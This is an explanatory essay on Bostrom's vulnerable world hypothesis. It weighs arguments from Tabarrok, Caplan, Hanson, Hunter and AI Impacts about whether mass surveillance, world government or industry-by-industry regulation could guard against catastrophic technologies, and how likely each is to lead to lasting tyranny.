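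Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for mass surveillance and world government, meaning a reason that other considerations might outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he leaves open. He does not claim that either would be good on balance, and he says almost nothing about their disadvantages because he considers them well known. In practice he would start with narrower measures, such as better oversight of biotechnology.

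Bostrom's most controversial suggestion is that governments might build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Building one would take years, but the warning before it was needed might be only hours or days. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it is risky. To reduce the risk, he suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, and showing officials only the information they need.

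Maxwell Tabarrok's *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* treats the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan. Several commenters objected that Bostrom analyses it without recommending it. Tabarrok conceded that some of his wording was sloppy, but pointed out that Bostrom writes in his paper's summary for policymakers that a general defence "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". The commenters are right about the paper as a whole, because that sentence describes what complete protection would require, not what governments should do. Still, Tabarrok's reading is understandable, since the sentence appears under "Policy Implications".

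### Could a surveillance state last?

Most totalitarian regimes have lasted only a few decades, according to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post on Econlib (2005), considers succession the key to making them last longer, because a regime needs future leaders who still believe in it. As long as free countries exist, a regime must either let its future leaders learn from abroad, which may destroy their faith in it, or fall behind its rivals. A world government would not face this choice because it would have no rivals.

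In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan later guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within a thousand years and lasting for at least a thousand more. He also warned that uniting the world against catastrophes may be more dangerous than the catastrophes themselves, though he has never lost sleep over it. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that no past regime came close to the dominance that stable totalitarianism requires, but suggests that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons may soon make it possible. Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

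Bostrom largely agrees about the danger. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

Whether surveillance is worth accepting depends on how bad lasting tyranny would be compared with devastation. Nobody has reliable figures for either probability, but suppose surveillance would remove an 8 per cent chance of devastation and add a 5 per cent chance of lasting tyranny. It would be worth accepting if the two were equally bad, but not if tyranny were twice as bad. Tyranny could well be worse than devastation, since at Bostrom's threshold for devastation 85 per cent of people survive and can rebuild, whereas a thousand-year tyranny would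 oppress dozens of generations.

### Abuse and lost benefits

Surveillance would have drawbacks even if honest people ran it. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post that presents its ideas as tentative, cites the legal scholar Neil Richards, who argues that people need privacy to develop unpopular ideas. The post also predicts that officials would use the system for more and more purposes, because watching for lesser crimes would be cheap once it existed. A semi-authoritarian government could use it against peaceful protesters. Anyone who wanted to do great harm would have a strong reason to seek a job inside the system. If the system seemed to work, people might neglect other defences and be unprepared when it failed.

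The independent approvals that Bostrom suggests would reduce some of these dangers, particularly abuse by a single official. They would help much less if one party came to control all the approving bodies.

Tabarrok is more worried about what a global surveillance state would do to stay in power. New industries create new centres of power, as merchants and manufacturers became in feudal Europe, so the state would have a reason to suppress harmless inventions along with dangerous ones. The world would lose the wealth from these inventions and any defences they might have provided. The state would also want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself and might look for further weapons to deter rebellion, so private citizens would be safe from one another but not from the people with access to these technologies.

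Some historical evidence supports this. By Tabarrok's figures, the Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. These cases are among the closest the world has come to Bostrom's threshold, and governments or conquering armies caused them. They are good evidence that states can be extremely dangerous, but weaker evidence about a world government, because some of the deaths came from wars between rivals, which a world government might prevent.

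One reader replied that a state with immensely powerful AI would not need to kill dissenters, since they could not threaten it. Tabarrok answered that Bostrom's paper mentions AI mainly as a way to analyse footage and does not assume that the state is invulnerable. Another reader suggested that it might be enough to keep a few activities under strong surveillance for a limited time. Tabarrok doubts that a government would give up such powers once it had them. Monitoring a few activities seems much less dangerous, but it would not stop a glass bomb.

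When access is restricted, the power of those who control it can also be a problem. In June 2026, for example, the American government's export order on Anthropic's models changed who could use them almost overnight.

### One government or many?

In *World Government Risks Collective Suicide*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that any government may at some point fall into a self-destructive mood or make a disastrous misjudgement. When there are many independent powers, others take over the land and resources of one that destroys itself, but nobody would be left to take over if a world government did so.

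How strong this argument is depends on how far each power's weapons reach. Suppose each government has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a suicidal decision:

| Arrangement | Median time until civilization ends |
| --- | --- |
| One world government that can destroy everyone | About 700 years |
| Ten powers, each able to destroy everyone | About 70 years |
| Ten powers, each able to destroy only itself | Almost unlimited, if survivors replace a failed power within a year |

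Hanson describes something like the bottom row. A commenter on the post pointed out that the United States and Russia can already threaten everyone, which is closer to the middle row. A world government, the commenter added, could reduce the number of such powers. The commenter also thought governments are less moody than Hanson assumes, because a new mood has to last for years before it wins enough elections.

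In a later post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers these dangers far from immediate, because present forms of government could not manage the whole world and would probably not last long if they tried. He worries more about a competent world government with bad goals. It might run on "futarchy", his proposal for voters to choose goals and betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. A futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping people content might achieve them very effectively while humanity slowly died out.

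Hanson also doubts that more control is as urgently needed as many people in technology believe. In his response to Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see data showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend either, partly because the heaviest weapons need large support teams. He adds that people who focus on extreme cases tend to make bad policy, and that anyone looking for overlooked benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for overlooked harms.

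The lack of a trend is a good argument against the claim that the danger is already growing steadily. It is a weaker argument against the vulnerable world hypothesis, which requires only one sudden discovery.

### The Buckling World Hypothesis

Bostrom treats stronger government as something the world could choose by degrees. *The Buckling World Hypothesis*, an essay by Rosco Hunter, suggests that advanced technology may instead push state power to one extreme or the other. Hunter's model works like a plastic ruler pressed at both ends. Under light force, the ruler stays straight and springs back from a small bend. Past a certain force, the straight position becomes unstable and the ruler buckles up or down. Technological progress corresponds to the force, and the power of the state to the bend.

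Mathematicians call this a pitchfork bifurcation. The simplest equation for it is d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − *x*³, where *x* would be how far state power is from its present middle level and *r* how far technology is beyond the threshold. When *r* is negative, any deviation shrinks to zero. When *r* is 1, even a tiny deviation grows until *x* reaches 1 or −1 and stays there. In Hunter's terms, one of these values is absolute tyranny and the other absolute anarchy.

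Hunter attributes the stability below the threshold to governments being unable to watch people closely enough to prevent revolts, and citizens lacking the means to threaten the state constantly. Advanced technology removes both limits. A government that feels threatened may build a surveillance state that nobody can overthrow. If it does not, it may collapse and leave dangerous technology scattered among the survivors.

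A commenter doubted that rulers behave this way and that the comparison tells us anything about states. Hunter replied that the ruler was only an informal introduction to a pattern found in many physical and biological systems. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but not evidence that states follow the pattern. Hunter also admits that a single threshold is a great simplification, that people can choose to develop technologies that reduce risk, and that a civilization, unlike a ruler, can resist. The model is useful mainly as a warning that moderate surveillance might not stay moderate.

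### Regulating one industry at a time

Governments have often held back a technology without monitoring everyone or halting progress in other fields. AI Impacts' main example is American nuclear power. Regulators kept adding requirements until building plants was uneconomic. Builders started no new plants between 1978 and 2013, and the first one started after that was finished in 2023. The economy probably grew more slowly as a result, but other industries continued to advance and the country did not become a police state. Trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines have become very rare for similar reasons. China arrested the one researcher known to have edited the genes of human babies.

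In the essay, AI Impacts responds to people who expect a long ban on advanced AI to require a worldwide police state. They fear that research would move to countries with weaker rules, and that better algorithms would eventually let people build such systems on a personal computer. AI Impacts argues that innovation depends on clusters of skill and money that do not move easily, and that research would slow once the skill and money had left the field. It adds that stopping an invention from spreading is much harder than preventing it, because imitators already know that the technology works.

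Most of its examples are pauses of about 50 years, so they are weak evidence about a ban meant to last a thousand. They also mostly involve reactors, hospitals and laboratories, which officials can find and license. They are therefore good evidence that governments can control a grey ball without a Panopticon, but much weaker evidence about a black ball that anyone could make at home, because officials would have no short list of places to inspect.
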